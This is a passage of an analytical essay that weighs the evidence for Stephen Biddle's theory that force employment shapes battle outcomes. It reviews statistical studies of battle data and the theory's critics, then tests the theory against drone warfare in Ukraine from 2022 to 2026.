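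The lesson spread slowly between fronts, however. Four weeks after Bishqab, the Taliban at Tarin Kowt still drove up an open road in a column. Biddle attributed this to poor communications, and found that units learned quickly from being bombed themselves but slowly from the experience of others. Some of what looks like learning also had other causes. Better-trained foreigners replaced Afghans who had died or gone home, and the trenches at Bai Beche dated from the Soviet war.

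Time alone does not explain who adapted. Hezbollah had six years to prepare southern Lebanon after Israel withdrew in 2000, and used them to dig well-hidden bunkers. The Iraqi army had twelve years after its defeat in 1991, with American aircraft overhead for most of them, and in 2003 it still left many of its troops exposed. Iraq had more money and more soldiers than al Qaeda or Hezbollah, but Saddam still feared his own officers, as he had before the defeat.

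Al Qaeda's fighters adapted quickly, but not quickly enough to hold Bai Beche. Those in the trenches had already learned to protect themselves, while their reserves were still driving along an open road, where American aircraft destroyed them. Once Dostum's cavalry broke through, nobody was left to form a second line, and Mazar-i-Sharif fell five days later.

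## Critics of the theory and tests across many wars

Biddle and his critics studied battles they expected to be revealing. Such battles can show how a theory works but not how often it holds. Measuring that requires many battles, including unremarkable ones, and some record of how each army fought. When Biddle published *Military Power* in 2004, the data on battles were poor and omitted force employment.

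### What Biddle could test

The main source was CDB90, a data set that Trevor Dupuy's research organization had compiled for the US Army. It gives troop numbers, casualties and counts of tanks, guns and air sorties. Its twentieth-century battles run from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904-05 to the Israeli invasion of Lebanon in 1982. After corrections there are 381, but they come from only 18 of the century's 46 wars between states, and Biddle acknowledged that 85 percent involve the United States, Germany or Israel.

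He could not test force employment directly with these data, so he tested the rival theories. He found that several measures of material strength failed to predict casualty ratios, and he called the standard measures of military capability "no better than coin flips" at predicting real outcomes. These results are stronger evidence against the rival theories than for his own. If numbers and equipment leave most of the variation unexplained, tactics could explain the rest, but so could morale, terrain or luck.

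In 2010, the political scientist Michael Beckley pointed out another weakness in the coin-flip result. Governments seldom fight when both sides can see who would win. In the wars that do break out, therefore, something else, such as greater determination, often makes up for the weaker side's lack of resources. Material strength will predict the outcomes of those wars poorly, even if it would have decided most of the wars that never happened.

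### Schooling, coups and culture

In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), Biddle and Stephen Long took a less direct approach. They assumed that an army's methods depend largely on the society behind it, so they relied on social traits that other researchers had already measured. They used years of schooling per person as a measure of human capital (the skills of the population that supplies the soldiers), coups in the five years before a war as a sign of bad relations between a government and its officers, and a country's majority religion as a very rough measure of its culture.

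Biddle and Long measured success by the loss-exchange ratio, the attacker's casualties divided by the defender's. An attacker who suffers 3,000 casualties and inflicts 2,000 has a ratio of 1.5. They used the logarithm of this ratio, which treats losing twice as many men as the enemy and losing half as many as equally far from an even exchange.

Missing data left them with 223 battles. An equation containing only democracy, troop numbers and weapon counts explained 4 percent of the variation in the results. When they added schooling, coups and culture, it explained 42 percent. Attackers from better-educated countries did better, and attackers whose countries had suffered more recent coups did worse. Neither numerical superiority nor the prevalence of tanks or ground-attack aircraft had a statistically detectable effect in any version of the equation.

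Most of this improvement came from the religious categories, so the result supports Biddle less strongly than it appears to. Without them the equation explained only 8 percent of the variation, and schooling no longer had a detectable effect. The two most influential categories were also very narrow. One covered American battles against Japan and North Korea between 1943 and 1951, and the other covered Israel's battles against Arab forces between 1948 and 1982. As Biddle and Long admitted, something about those particular opponents made a large difference, but culture may be the wrong name for it. The effect of coups is more secure because it remained when they removed the religious categories. It also agrees with Talmadge's account of how Saddam Hussein's political controls weakened his army.

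We can learn little about technology from the equation. Biddle and Long divided the tanks on both sides by the troops on both sides, so their figure measures whether a battle involved many tanks, not which side had better ones. CDB90 does not record makes or models, and a tank from 1918 counts the same as one from 1982. The data can therefore be used to test the theory that tanks generally favor attackers, but they are of almost no use for testing the theory that the side with better tanks wins.

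Many of the numbers are also wrong. In 1984, reviewers from Army historical bodies and the US Military Academy checked 159 entries for eight randomly chosen battles. They found 67 percent wrong and another 18 percent questionable. The Army then revised the data twice. Biddle and Long removed battles that appeared more than once, compared 33 entries with official histories, and found that six were off by at least 20 percent.

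They defended the data by arguing that random errors hide real effects more often than they create false ones. That is a fair defense of their finding about coups. But by the same reasoning, as they conceded, their failure to find an effect of troop numbers or tanks deserves less weight, and this is the result that most damages Biddle's rivals. Random errors in casualty figures would not bias the estimates, but random errors in troop or tank counts tend to push the estimated effect of troops or tanks toward zero, so bad data could produce this result more easily than the others.

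### Why numbers seem to matter in some studies and not in others

Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt, in *On the Production of Victory* (2002), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about numerical superiority. They studied battles from 1600 to 1973 and found that it remained crucial throughout, and that leadership, morale and surprise also remained important despite technological progress. They used the same battle data, but included more than 200 battles fought before 1900 and asked who won instead of how many men each side lost.

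Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of which outcome to measure. Suppose an attacker with 30,000 men loses 6,000 and drives off a defender who had 10,000 and lost 3,000. The attacker probably won because of his larger numbers, but his loss-exchange ratio of 2 makes his army look poor. Beckley made this objection to Biddle's test. A casualty ratio measures how well each soldier fights, and there is little reason to expect a bigger army to have better soldiers. States with plenty of men and little money often accept heavy losses. The Soviet Union won the Winter War of 1939-40 despite suffering more than five casualties for every Finnish one.

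Biddle's own definition of military capability includes taking and holding ground as well as limiting losses. Biddle and Long reported that their results did not change materially when they used territory gained or speed of advance as the measure, which partly answers Beckley. Still, the study does not justify ignoring the size of the enemy's army when predicting who will win.

Studies of whole wars also find that material strength matters more than Biddle's coin-flip comparison suggests. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013) compared wealth, democracy and relative military capability as predictors of victory in wars between states. All three contributed, but military capability was the most powerful and consistent predictor. The apparent advantage of democracies depended on whether the analysis counted Israel as Western. A few countries that fight often and keep good records can change the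 results in this field.

### Wealth as a rival explanation

Beckley thought Biddle and Long had overlooked economic development. Rich countries tend to have more schools, fewer coups and more democratic governments, so any of these could appear to improve an army when the real cause was wealth. He added income per person to Biddle and Long's data and ran the equation again.

Richer sides suffered fewer losses for each enemy casualty. Once Beckley accounted for income, schooling and the two religious categories that had been so influential no longer had detectable effects. Israel's superiority over its Arab enemies, for instance, now seemed to owe more to its wealth than to either side's culture. The effect of income remained when Beckley measured development by energy use or steel production, when he dropped the extreme cases, and when he switched to a separate set of two-country wars. Coups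 still mattered, but he doubted that they measured relations between rulers and officers, because a dictator who has thoroughly crippled his army may never face one.

Beckley's finding is a serious problem for the claim that education or culture explains good armies, but a much smaller one for Biddle's theory of battle. Beckley accepted Biddle's account of why troops need difficult tactics to survive modern firepower, but argued that wealthy states are better at producing both the equipment and the skill. Poverty reduced both in the Soviet army, for example. Its tank engines reportedly wore out within 500 hours, so it kept its tanks in storage and brought them out for exercises once or twice a year, which gave crews too little practice to learn to fight in them.

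That example also shows why income cannot settle whether skill or technology matters more, since a rich army usually has more of both. The most useful cases are armies that were strong in one but not the other, such as Hezbollah in 2006 or the North Vietnamese army, but these are too rare to have much influence on an average over hundreds of battles.

### Testing the modern system directly

Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz (2012) set out to test the modern system itself in *What Determines Military Victory?* They looked at decisive battles and judged each army by whether it won or lost. But a researcher can identify a war's decisive battle only by knowing how the war ended, and the result of a battle doesn't show how heavy the winner's losses were. A simple count of wins would record the main campaign of China's 1979 war with Vietnam only as a Chinese victory, although the Vietnamese inflicted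 such heavy losses that China decided against going on to Hanoi.

Even a clear link between the modern system and victory would have two possible explanations. The modern system may be just one of several signs of a good army, and may do little by itself. Or it may be how good armies win, in which case wealth, training and sound relations with the government help because they make the modern system possible. The answer matters to a general deciding how to train troops, but statistics cannot easily separate the two explanations if the same armies score well on every measure.

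### The danger of circular reasoning

All these studies face the problem of measuring skill without looking at who won. Dupuy, for example, used combat models to calculate the result he would expect from each side's numbers, weapons, terrain and posture, compared it with what had happened, and attributed the difference to the quality of the troops. Anything he had left out of the calculation, including luck, could be counted as skill. Repeated results were a partial safeguard, because an army that beats expectations in battle after battle probably isn't just lucky. But a skill score derived from battle results cannot also serve as evidence that skill caused those results.

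CDB90's ratings of morale, leadership and surprise carry a similar risk. The people who assigned them knew the outcomes, and it is hard to rate a defeated general's leadership highly. Rotte and Schmidt used such ratings, while Biddle and Long deliberately left them out. Researchers who code the modern system from histories face the same risk, because historians write more about the errors of defeated armies, and a defense that collapsed on the first day will look shallower in hindsight than one that held.

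Defeat can also cause bad tactics. In 1991 many Iraqi crews left their tanks because they had learned to do so during weeks of bombing, and the threat of air attack made it harder for their commanders to coordinate. A researcher who counted empty tanks and uncoordinated counterattacks as poor force employment would be attributing part of the effect of American aircraft to differences in skill.

Biddle and Long avoided the circularity by using schooling and coups recorded before each war began, but these are indirect measures of how an army fights. A country with excellent schools can still have an army that digs its trenches in the wrong place. The two attacks at the Arghestan Bridge come closer to testing the theory, because a witness described how each force moved as well as which one succeeded. A large study could work in the same way if its coders saw only descriptions of training, deployments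 and orders from before the fighting, with the results removed.

Testing Biddle's central claim, that skill and technology interact, would take more than good measures of skill. An equation like Biddle and Long's estimates one effect for each factor, so a given change in equipment multiplies the loss-exchange ratio by the same amount in every battle. Biddle's simulations of 73 Easting suggest that the effect varies, since the value of thermal sights depended on which mistakes the Iraqis made. To test for this in real battles, a researcher would have to record each side's skill and weapon quality, then add a term to the equation for the combination of the two.

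Data on weapons are improving. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, by Hariri and Wingender, records when countries adopted each of 29 arms technologies. This would show which side in a war had access to a weapon, but not how many it had or how well its troops used it. There is still no comparable record of force employment.

### The 2005 roundtable

In June 2005 *The Journal of Strategic Studies* published essays on *Military Power* by Eliot Cohen, Lawrence Freedman, Martin van Creveld and, writing together, Michael Horowitz and Stephen Rosen. A reply from Biddle followed. In *Evolution or Revolution?*, Horowitz and Rosen (2005) called the book a major contribution. They thought political scientists often built theories on power while making little effort to understand where it came from. The objections in the discussion were more about how widely the theory applied than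 about whether its account of infantry and tanks was right.

Freedman asked in his title whether Biddle wrote a theory of battle or a theory of war. Armies fight battles for political purposes, and a state can win most of them and still lose the war, as the United States did in Vietnam. But Biddle never promised a theory of war, and he expected conventional warfare to remain central. His narrow scope is reasonable for a scholar who wants a testable claim, but it is less helpful to a government, which must first decide how much to spend on conventional war.

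Leaving out naval war and most independent use of air power is a more damaging limit, because technology may matter more there. In July 1940 a British fleet attacked French warships in harbor at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria, killing about 1,300 men and losing two. No land battle in a later database of wars from 1816 to 1990 was so one-sided. Surprise and the anchored target explain much of this, so the attack doesn't prove that better ships always win. But Biddle himself attributes armies' survival to their ability to use terrain, which gives no reason to expect fleets or air forces to survive in the same way. Events at sea or in the air can also decide whether an army reaches the battlefield.

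Horowitz and Rosen's title pointed to a different difficulty, that the modern system itself looks like a revolution in military affairs. The changes of 1914-18 in weapons, methods and organization fit the definition in *Cavalry to Computer* well. Biddle himself ranks them above any other military innovation of the century, so he must accept that revolutions happen. He denies that new equipment alone produced this one, and that anything since has displaced it.

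That position is consistent, but it limits his theory. If the methods of land warfare changed fundamentally within a few years once, they could do so again, and his theory does not predict when. It explains much more about how armies adapt their existing methods to better weapons than about how an entirely new set of methods would arise. The armies of 1914 had decades of experience with rifles and artillery, yet most of their commanders misjudged what the next war would require.

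The same difficulty applies to forecasts. Biddle saw gradual change from 1918 to 2004, but a long record of gradual change cannot rule out a sudden break. This objection would be decisive if he had only extended the trend, but he also explained it by arguing that terrain still protects troops who know how to use it. His forecast should hold as long as terrain offers that protection, so later wars can prove him wrong.

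We cannot learn from the large studies how close armies have come to losing that protection. The battles Biddle and Long studied end in 1982, before precision weapons were common in land warfare. Almost all the evidence on whether those weapons changed anything comes from the case studies of Iraq, Afghanistan and Lebanon.

### How much the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that armies of similar size and equipment can differ greatly in how well they fight. Case studies and statistics both support it, and even Beckley, who defends material explanations, treats the quality of an army as separate from its size. There is also good evidence that political insecurity damages armies, although coups are an imperfect measure of that insecurity.

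The evidence that the modern system in particular causes these differences is weaker. It comes mainly from case studies, because Biddle and Long's study and Beckley's both measured the society behind an army instead of the army's methods. The evidence that force employment generally matters more than numbers or technology is weaker still. Whether it matters more than numbers depends on how success is defined, and the battle data barely measure the quality of weapons.

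No large study has tested whether skill and technology interact as Biddle describes, or whether results between two skilled armies change little as weapons improve, as he expects. Testing the second claim would require a long war between armies that could both adapt, with modern sensors and guided weapons on each side.

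## Drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a war of that kind. By mid-2026, after more than four years of fighting, both armies had changed their methods many times, and drones had become each side's main precision weapon. Drones had already played a large part in several smaller wars, and many analysts took this as proof that a revolution had begun.

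### Drone wars before Ukraine

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined the fighting in western Libya in 2019-20, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh to see whether drones evaded air defenses, let poor armies fight rich ones on equal terms, and made close combat unnecessary. They studied large drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which weighs more than 600 kilograms at takeoff, stays airborne for hours and fires guided weapons.

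Their explanation extends Biddle's theory to the air. Aircraft have to hide from radars and missiles, whose crews have to find the aircraft without revealing themselves. Both tasks take practiced crews, modern equipment and close coordination, and a side that lacks them suffers badly.

In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan turned old An-2 light aircraft into remote-controlled decoys. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the decoys, which revealed the radars' positions. Azerbaijan then struck them with anti-radar missiles and loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area before diving into a target. Its drones destroyed about 60 air defense systems early in the war and could then attack tanks almost freely. Armenia later brought in newer missiles, and Russian jammers interfered with the drones' control signals, but these defenses were too limited and arrived too late.

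Something similar happened in Syria's Idlib region in early 2020. Turkish troops located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, and Turkish drones attacked the soldiers or passed their positions to artillery. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when the Syrians stopped using phones and sent orders on paper.

These cases show that the effect of large drones depended heavily on the enemy, but they are weaker evidence that skill was the main reason. Most of Armenia's missile systems were designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and Azerbaijan spent more than three times as much on defense in 2020, so Armenia was behind in equipment as well as training. Calcara and colleagues accept that the modern system depends much more on technology in the air than on land.

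The opening months of the war in Ukraine supported Calcara and colleagues' argument. Ukraine's Bayraktar TB2 drones did great damage to Russian columns on open roads, until the Russians stopped exposing their columns and organized their air defenses. According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine lost nearly all its TB2s within months. Much smaller and cheaper drones, which Calcara and colleagues had not studied, replaced them.

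### What Biddle measured in 2023

Biddle's *Foreign Affairs* article of 2023, *Back in the Trenches*, judged the new weapons by their results. If they had made the battlefield radically deadlier, he reasoned, armies should be losing men and machines faster than in earlier great wars, and attackers should have stopped gaining ground. Vandenbroeck's *The Ukraine Trenches* reproduces his figures for tanks:

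| Army and period | Tanks lost, as a share of those held at the start |
|---|---|
| Britain, four days at Amiens, 1918 | 98% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union, 1944 | 80% |
| Russia, first 350 days from February 2022 | 50% to 96% |
| Ukraine, same period | at least 51% |

The lower Russian figure counts only the 1,688 losses that the open-source group Oryx had confirmed from photographs, and the higher one is based on the Ukrainian defense ministry's claim of 3,253. Rates above 100 percent are possible because armies also lose tanks they receive during the year. Aircraft loss rates were also lower in Ukraine than in World War II. Ukraine had lost more than a third of its prewar air fleet in almost a year and a half, whereas Germany in 1943 lost two and a half times as many aircraft as it had at the start of the year.

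Biddle assumed that Ukrainian artillery caused 85 percent of the ministry's total of 146,820 Russian casualties in the first year. Dividing that share by the roughly 1.65 million shells Ukraine fired gives about eight casualties per hundred shells, compared with about three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw steady growth of around 0.05 casualties per hundred shells a year over a century, with no jump when drones began finding targets for the guns.

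Three data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the last one is uncertain. If the ministry's total counted only the dead, adding the wounded would multiply the rate several times, and the growth since 1945 would look much less gradual. The tank figures are limited too, because an army that hides its tanks because it is afraid to use them will also report moderate losses. Stable losses therefore show that armies have adapted, but not what they gave up to do so. The ground they gain is a better measure of what they gave up.

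The early record of ground gained favored Biddle. Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, pointed out that Russia's badly executed invasion had taken more than 110,000 square kilometers in less than a month. Ukraine regained over 50,000 around Kyiv that spring, though the Russians withdrew from much of that land instead of losing it in battle. In September Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometers near Kharkiv in under two weeks. Yet the Russians took ten months to capture the city of Bakhmut and suffered perhaps 60,000 to 100,000 casualties. Both armies had drones and guided weapons throughout, so the weapons alone could not explain why some attacks succeeded and others stalled.

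Biddle attributed the difference to how each area was defended. In the summer of 2022 the Russian army was too small for the front it held. It put its better units into deep, prepared positions around Kherson in the south and left weaker units in a thin line near Kharkiv, with little behind them. The Ukrainians broke through at Kharkiv, but at Kherson they fought for over a month with heavy casualties and little progress. They did better there once the Russians, with a wide river behind them, could no longer supply their troops.

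*How the Battle for the Donbas Shaped Ukraine's Success* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2022) gives more credit to the fighting earlier that year, when the Ukrainians inflicted such losses in the Donbas that the Russian army could not hold its whole front. The two explanations are compatible, because an army that has lost many soldiers has to leave part of its front weak. But the institute's explanation gives attrition a larger role than Biddle's does, and a general who accepted it would expect to spend months wearing the enemy down before any clever maneuver could work.

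In June 2023 Ukraine attacked again in the south, with Western tanks and newly trained brigades, but this time the Russians had built trenches and minefields in depth. *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine*, from the American research center CSIS, measures the main advance at 7.6 kilometers by late August, or about 90 meters a day, compared with 590 meters a day at Kherson the year before. In early 2024 Biddle argued in *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum* that breakthroughs had long required a defender whose positions were shallow, ill-prepared, poorly supplied or held by unwilling troops, and that Russian defenses no longer had these weaknesses. The Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs* summarizes his explanation as an orthodox defense in depth.

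That explains 2023 well, though perhaps not completely. CSIS found the advance slow even compared with earlier offensives in which the attacker had little help from surprise or air superiority. Biddle's figures and examples also come from the first two years of the war, before small drones replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties.

### The zone behind the front

*The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2023 a Ukrainian drone commander described a weapon that had begun to change the war, the first-person-view (FPV) drone. This small aircraft carries an explosive charge, and its operator wears goggles that show the view from its camera and flies it into the target. A typical radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (Kyiv Independent, 2026).

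Most attack drones have crude cameras and short flights, so they rely on more expensive scouting drones to find targets. Ukraine's Delta system puts reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers on one shared map. Zagorodnyuk (2026) writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that crews can attack within minutes of a sighting, and sometimes within seconds. He points out that this is a version of the network-centric warfare the Pentagon promoted in the late 1990s, built with far less money.

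Together, scout and attack drones make any movement dangerous in a belt of land on both sides of the front. In *America's Drone Delusion*, a late 2025 essay in Foreign Affairs, the British airpower specialist Justin Bronk wrote that the belt extends six to 12 miles (roughly 10 to 20 kilometers) from the front line. Trucks that could once drive within sight of the trenches now have to unload much further back. Soldiers carry the supplies forward on foot, or send them by drone or small unmanned vehicle.

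Bigger drones reach beyond this belt. By the spring of 2026 Ukraine was regularly hitting air defenses, fuel depots and command posts 20 to 200 kilometers behind the front. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that the Russians used to keep depots 60 to 80 kilometers from the front but had moved them to 100 or 120 kilometers away, and some into Russia itself. Strikes at this depth slow both sides of the race in Biddle's model, because they delay an attacker's supplies as well as a defender's reinforcements.

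Bronk estimated in late 2025 that small drones caused up to 70 percent of casualties in some parts of the front. The Kyiv Independent put the figure for the whole battlefield at about 80 percent in May 2026, and Zagorodnyuk credits Ukraine's drone units, which have a fifth of the country's military personnel, with more than 80 percent of enemy casualties. Artillery caused most of the casualties in Biddle's calculation. On these figures it no longer does, so casualties per shell no longer measure how deadly the battlefield is.

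His measure can still be roughly calculated for drones. According to the Hoover Institution, Ukraine uses 9,000 a day. Its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported that 35,203 Russian soldiers were "eliminated or seriously wounded" in April 2026. If drones caused 80 percent of those losses, every hundred drones killed or seriously wounded about ten soldiers, not far above the eight casualties per hundred shells in 2022. The comparison is rough because the 9,000 include drones that never attack soldiers and Fedorov's total leaves out light wounds. Soldiers are also harder to hit now because they have spread out much further.

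Even so, the estimate supports Biddle's warning in a 2023 talk for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Military Strategy in the Contemporary World*, that people judge drones by videos of successful strikes because nobody posts footage of a drone that missed or found nothing. A single FPV drone is not a wonder weapon, but drones dominate the front because Ukraine can afford thousands of them a day and because a drone, unlike a shell, can follow a moving man or truck.

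### Jammers, cables and cameras

Biddle expected both armies to counter new weapons quickly, and they did. In the first year, most small drones were commercial models that received their instructions on standard radio frequencies, so a jammer could cut the link by broadcasting noise on them. Within months, operators had new software that let them switch frequencies. Jammers then had to cover more frequencies, which takes more power and makes their signal easier for the enemy to trace. Jammers also disrupt friendly drones.

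Fiber-optic control removed the radio link. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, and pictures and commands travel through the cable, where jammers cannot disrupt them. But the drone has to carry the spool, and the cable can snag. Both armies buy most of their cable from China, and by May 2026 the price of a 50-kilometer spool had risen from about $300 to $2,500. The increase hurt Russia more because it had invested heavily in cable-guided drones.

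Onboard target recognition is the other way to counter jamming. The operator flies the drone toward a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and software then tracks the vehicle's image and steers the last stretch alone. The software only has to keep the same group of pixels in the center of the picture for a few seconds. It takes over where the link is most likely to fail, because jamming is often strongest close to the target and a low-flying drone may lose its signal behind trees or a hill.

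The Hornet, a Ukrainian-operated drone that costs about $5,000 and has a range of up to 200 kilometers, can engage targets semi-autonomously. But Meduza reported in July 2026 that every drone still needed at least one human operator, and Zagorodnyuk describes fully autonomous weapons as immature and often disappointing in battle. The supply of trained operators therefore limits both armies. According to Putiata, Russia tried to recruit students as pilots and in four months found only 16 percent of the number it wanted. Drones that could search for and choose targets without an operator would remove this limit, and factory output would then matter more than how many people an army could train.

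Both armies also use simpler defenses, such as nets, metal cages over vehicles, and shotguns that infantry fire at drones. Interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them, have had more effect on the wider fight. The Ukrainians have used them to bring down thousands of mid-sized Russian scouting drones, and FPV crews have trouble finding targets without those scouts. Russian forces locate Ukrainian drone operators by their radio signals and attack them with artillery, other drones or heavy bombs. Ukrainian losses among operators rose quickly in the spring and summer of 2025, according to Bronk's earlier article for RUSI, the British defense institute where he works (*NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'*, 2025).

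These measures have made each successful strike harder and more expensive, which is the pattern Biddle predicted, though none has ended the danger. In earlier wars, adaptation also let skilled attackers move again, but so far it has done this much less in Ukraine.

### Advancing in twos and threes

Russian commanders responded to drones by mostly abandoning large formations. Zagorodnyuk describes assault groups of a few soldiers who spread out and stay hidden as they advance. They move on foot, preferably in fog or rain, when drones have poor visibility or cannot fly. They shelter in cellars and tree lines and slip through the wide gaps that Ukraine's shortage of infantry leaves between its positions. Those who survive gather behind the Ukrainian front line, where they can attack lightly protected drone crews and mortar teams. Preparing to advance a hundred meters can take days or weeks,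 according to Meduza, and artillery and aircraft still do a significant share of that work.

The German assault groups in Operation Michael also bypassed strongpoints, but whole divisions followed them through the gaps with guns and supply wagons. Near Dobropillia in August 2025, small Russian groups got 10 kilometers or more past the front in a few days. Larger units could not follow them through the drone zone. Ukraine sent in fresh brigades, which stopped the advance and cut off some of the infiltrators.

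Russia still gained ground through 2025, slowly and with heavy losses, but its advance largely stalled in 2026. Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the Kyiv Independent that the Ukrainians had developed ways to counter infiltration and had moved ahead in parts of the small-drone war. The Russians also lost access to Starlink, the American satellite internet service that Ukrainian crews rely on. Russia had concentrated its drone units in a separate branch, which Putiata says took drones away from the brigades that had to attack.

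Russia took 141 square kilometers in April 2026, according to the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState. Fedorov's figure of 35,203 Russian casualties that month works out to about 250 killed or seriously wounded for each square kilometer. Both numbers come from the Ukrainian side, and Fedorov has an obvious interest in reporting high Russian losses. But even if the true number is half his figure, Russia lost a large number of soldiers for very little land.

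Armies have suffered this many casualties for so little ground before. On the Somme in 1916, the British and French suffered roughly 2,000 for each square kilometer they gained. But stopping an attack now takes fewer soldiers. The Germans on the Somme had packed trenches and massed artillery, while the Ukrainians in 2026 held a front of more than 600 miles with few infantry.

### Revolution or substitute

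Zagorodnyuk, who was Ukraine's defense minister in 2019-20, thinks this is a revolution in military affairs. New equipment alone does not meet his test. Existing methods must stop producing their usual results, so that an army that keeps using them can no longer compete. He finds several changes that meet this test. Guided weapons used to be scarce and expensive, but Ukraine now makes millions of them a year. Control of the air used to protect an army on the ground, but drones at treetop height can now keep killing soldiers even when fighter aircraft control the sky above. Units modify their own drones in weeks or even days, faster than an ordinary procurement system can.

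Organizations have changed too, as the definition of a revolution requires. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukraine, which once had no formal specialty for drone operators, created the world's first separate branch for unmanned systems. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American research group, argues that the war has shown classic combined-arms maneuver to be incompatible with modern combat. Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones challenge the old principle of concentrating force. A commander can concentrate firepower without gathering soldiers in one place, because drone crews scattered across many kilometers can all strike the same crossroads.

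Bronk, by contrast, thinks Ukraine came to depend on drones because it ran short of shells, missiles, equipment and people. Ukrainian forces inflicted Russia's worst defeats of the first two years with massed artillery, antitank missiles and motivated infantry. Many Ukrainian commanders still prefer missiles and artillery when they can get them, because a missile or a guided shell arrives sooner than an FPV drone and destroys an armored vehicle more reliably. Drones also benefit from minefields, which channel Russian forces, and from artillery and long-range missiles, which force them to spread out. Bronk argues that if an army bought drones and neglected its other weapons, its drones would be much easier to counter.

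He also doubts that drones explain Ukraine's retreats in 2024 and 2025. Russian aircraft dropped hundreds of glide bombs each week. These bombs carry 500 to 3,000 kilograms, and their wings let aircraft release them from more than 40 miles behind the front. They can collapse bunkers that would protect soldiers from any small drone. He argues that an air force able to operate freely over the front would still be the most efficient way to break a defense, as Israel's aircraft showed against Iran in 2025.

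Part of Bronk's case is now out of date. In 2025 he pointed out that Ukraine was steadily losing ground despite having one of the best drone forces in the world. A year later the Russian advance had stalled, and the observers whom the Kyiv Independent interviewed attributed much of this to drones. Bronk had already conceded that drones were a large part of the reason Russia had not broken through. Drones may have begun as a substitute for artillery, but they could still change how armies fight, as gunpowder weapons did after beginning as poor replacements for good archers.

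Biddle's argument is stronger on why the front stopped moving. Neither side controls the air, which Biddle attributed in his 2023 talk to the constant, expensive practice needed to suppress air defenses. The Russian air force had never paid for the flying hours. Both armies had also lost their best armored units early in the war. Salinas and LeVay (2026) ask in their title, *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, whether drones look so dominant because the armies facing them maneuver badly. If so, that would fit Biddle's argument that new weapons do heavy damage to armies that lack the skill to evade them.

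Skeptics can also point to earlier false alarms. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* notes that in 2004 Biddle named six inventions whose effect on war people had overestimated, from dynamite and the machine gun to the atom bomb. These examples are a reason to demand good evidence, but they cannot show that the evidence from Ukraine is bad.

### Whether scattered troops can still advance

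Soldiers have been spreading out for two centuries. By Biddle's figures, nineteenth-century armies put roughly 2,500 to 25,000 troops on each square mile of battlefield. The number had fallen tenfold by 1918 and tenfold again by 1945. He also calculated that one volley from an artillery battalion can wipe out a company of 100 soldiers bunched on a 200-yard front. Spread over 1,000 yards, the same company might lose fewer than ten, and perhaps five if it is partly hidden. Two soldiers in a cellar are even more dispersed, and a $100,000 guided shell is too expensive to be worth firing at them. FPV drones changed this because, at $350 each, they are cheap enough to use against a single soldier.

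But the modern system was supposed to let armies attack as well as survive, and an attack needs enough people in one place to take ground and keep it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker sends 24 soldiers toward a village each day, and the defenders can remove up to 10 a day once they arrive. If half get through, 12 arrive each day and the force in the village grows by two a day, reaching 60 after a month. If better drones cut the share who get through to a third, only 8 arrive each day and the defenders remove them all. A modest improvement in drones can therefore stop a slow advance, even if the attackers hide as well as before. Something like this may have happened between 2025 and 2026.

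Suppression has also become harder. Shellfire can keep the machine gunners facing an attack under cover, but a drone crew may sit in a basement 10 kilometers back, where the attackers cannot see it. Artillery also fires from out of sight, and armies learned to locate the guns and shell them first, as the Germans did on the opening morning of Operation Michael. Russian forces now hunt drone operators for the same reason, but drone crews are harder to find than guns, because a crew is only a few people with an antenna and a cable-guided drone sends out no control signal to trace.

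The Ukrainian front is the hardest evidence for Biddle to explain. In his theory, attackers can break through a thin defense that has few reserves, and from 2024 onward much of Ukraine's front was short of infantry. Russia attacked it for more than two years with superior numbers and heavy bombs without breaking through. Biddle could answer that drone coverage 20 kilometers deep is a form of depth, and that the Russian infantry were too poorly trained to exploit any gap. Both answers are reasonable, but with the first he would concede that drones can now do part of what once required rows of trenches and a mobile reserve.

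Ukraine's attack on Russia's Kursk region fits Biddle's theory much better. In August 2024 Ukrainian brigades crossed the border, where Russia had few troops, and within a week Ukraine's top commander reported control of about 1,000 square kilometers. Both armies already had large numbers of FPV drones, but Russia had few drone crews or soldiers there, and surprise and speed worked much as they had at Kharkiv. The advance stopped once Russia brought up reserves and drone units, and by the following spring Russia had retaken nearly all the ground. Breakthroughs were therefore still possible in 2024, at least where nobody had yet built the drone zone.

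Biddle said that weapons able to defeat the protection of terrain would overturn the modern system. Drones cannot yet do this against soldiers who stay still, because they carry too little explosive to destroy strong fortifications and often cannot reach people in basements. They have come much closer against soldiers and vehicles that have to move. Biddle's theory did not anticipate that terrain would still protect a dug-in defender but give much less protection to an attacker who has to leave cover.

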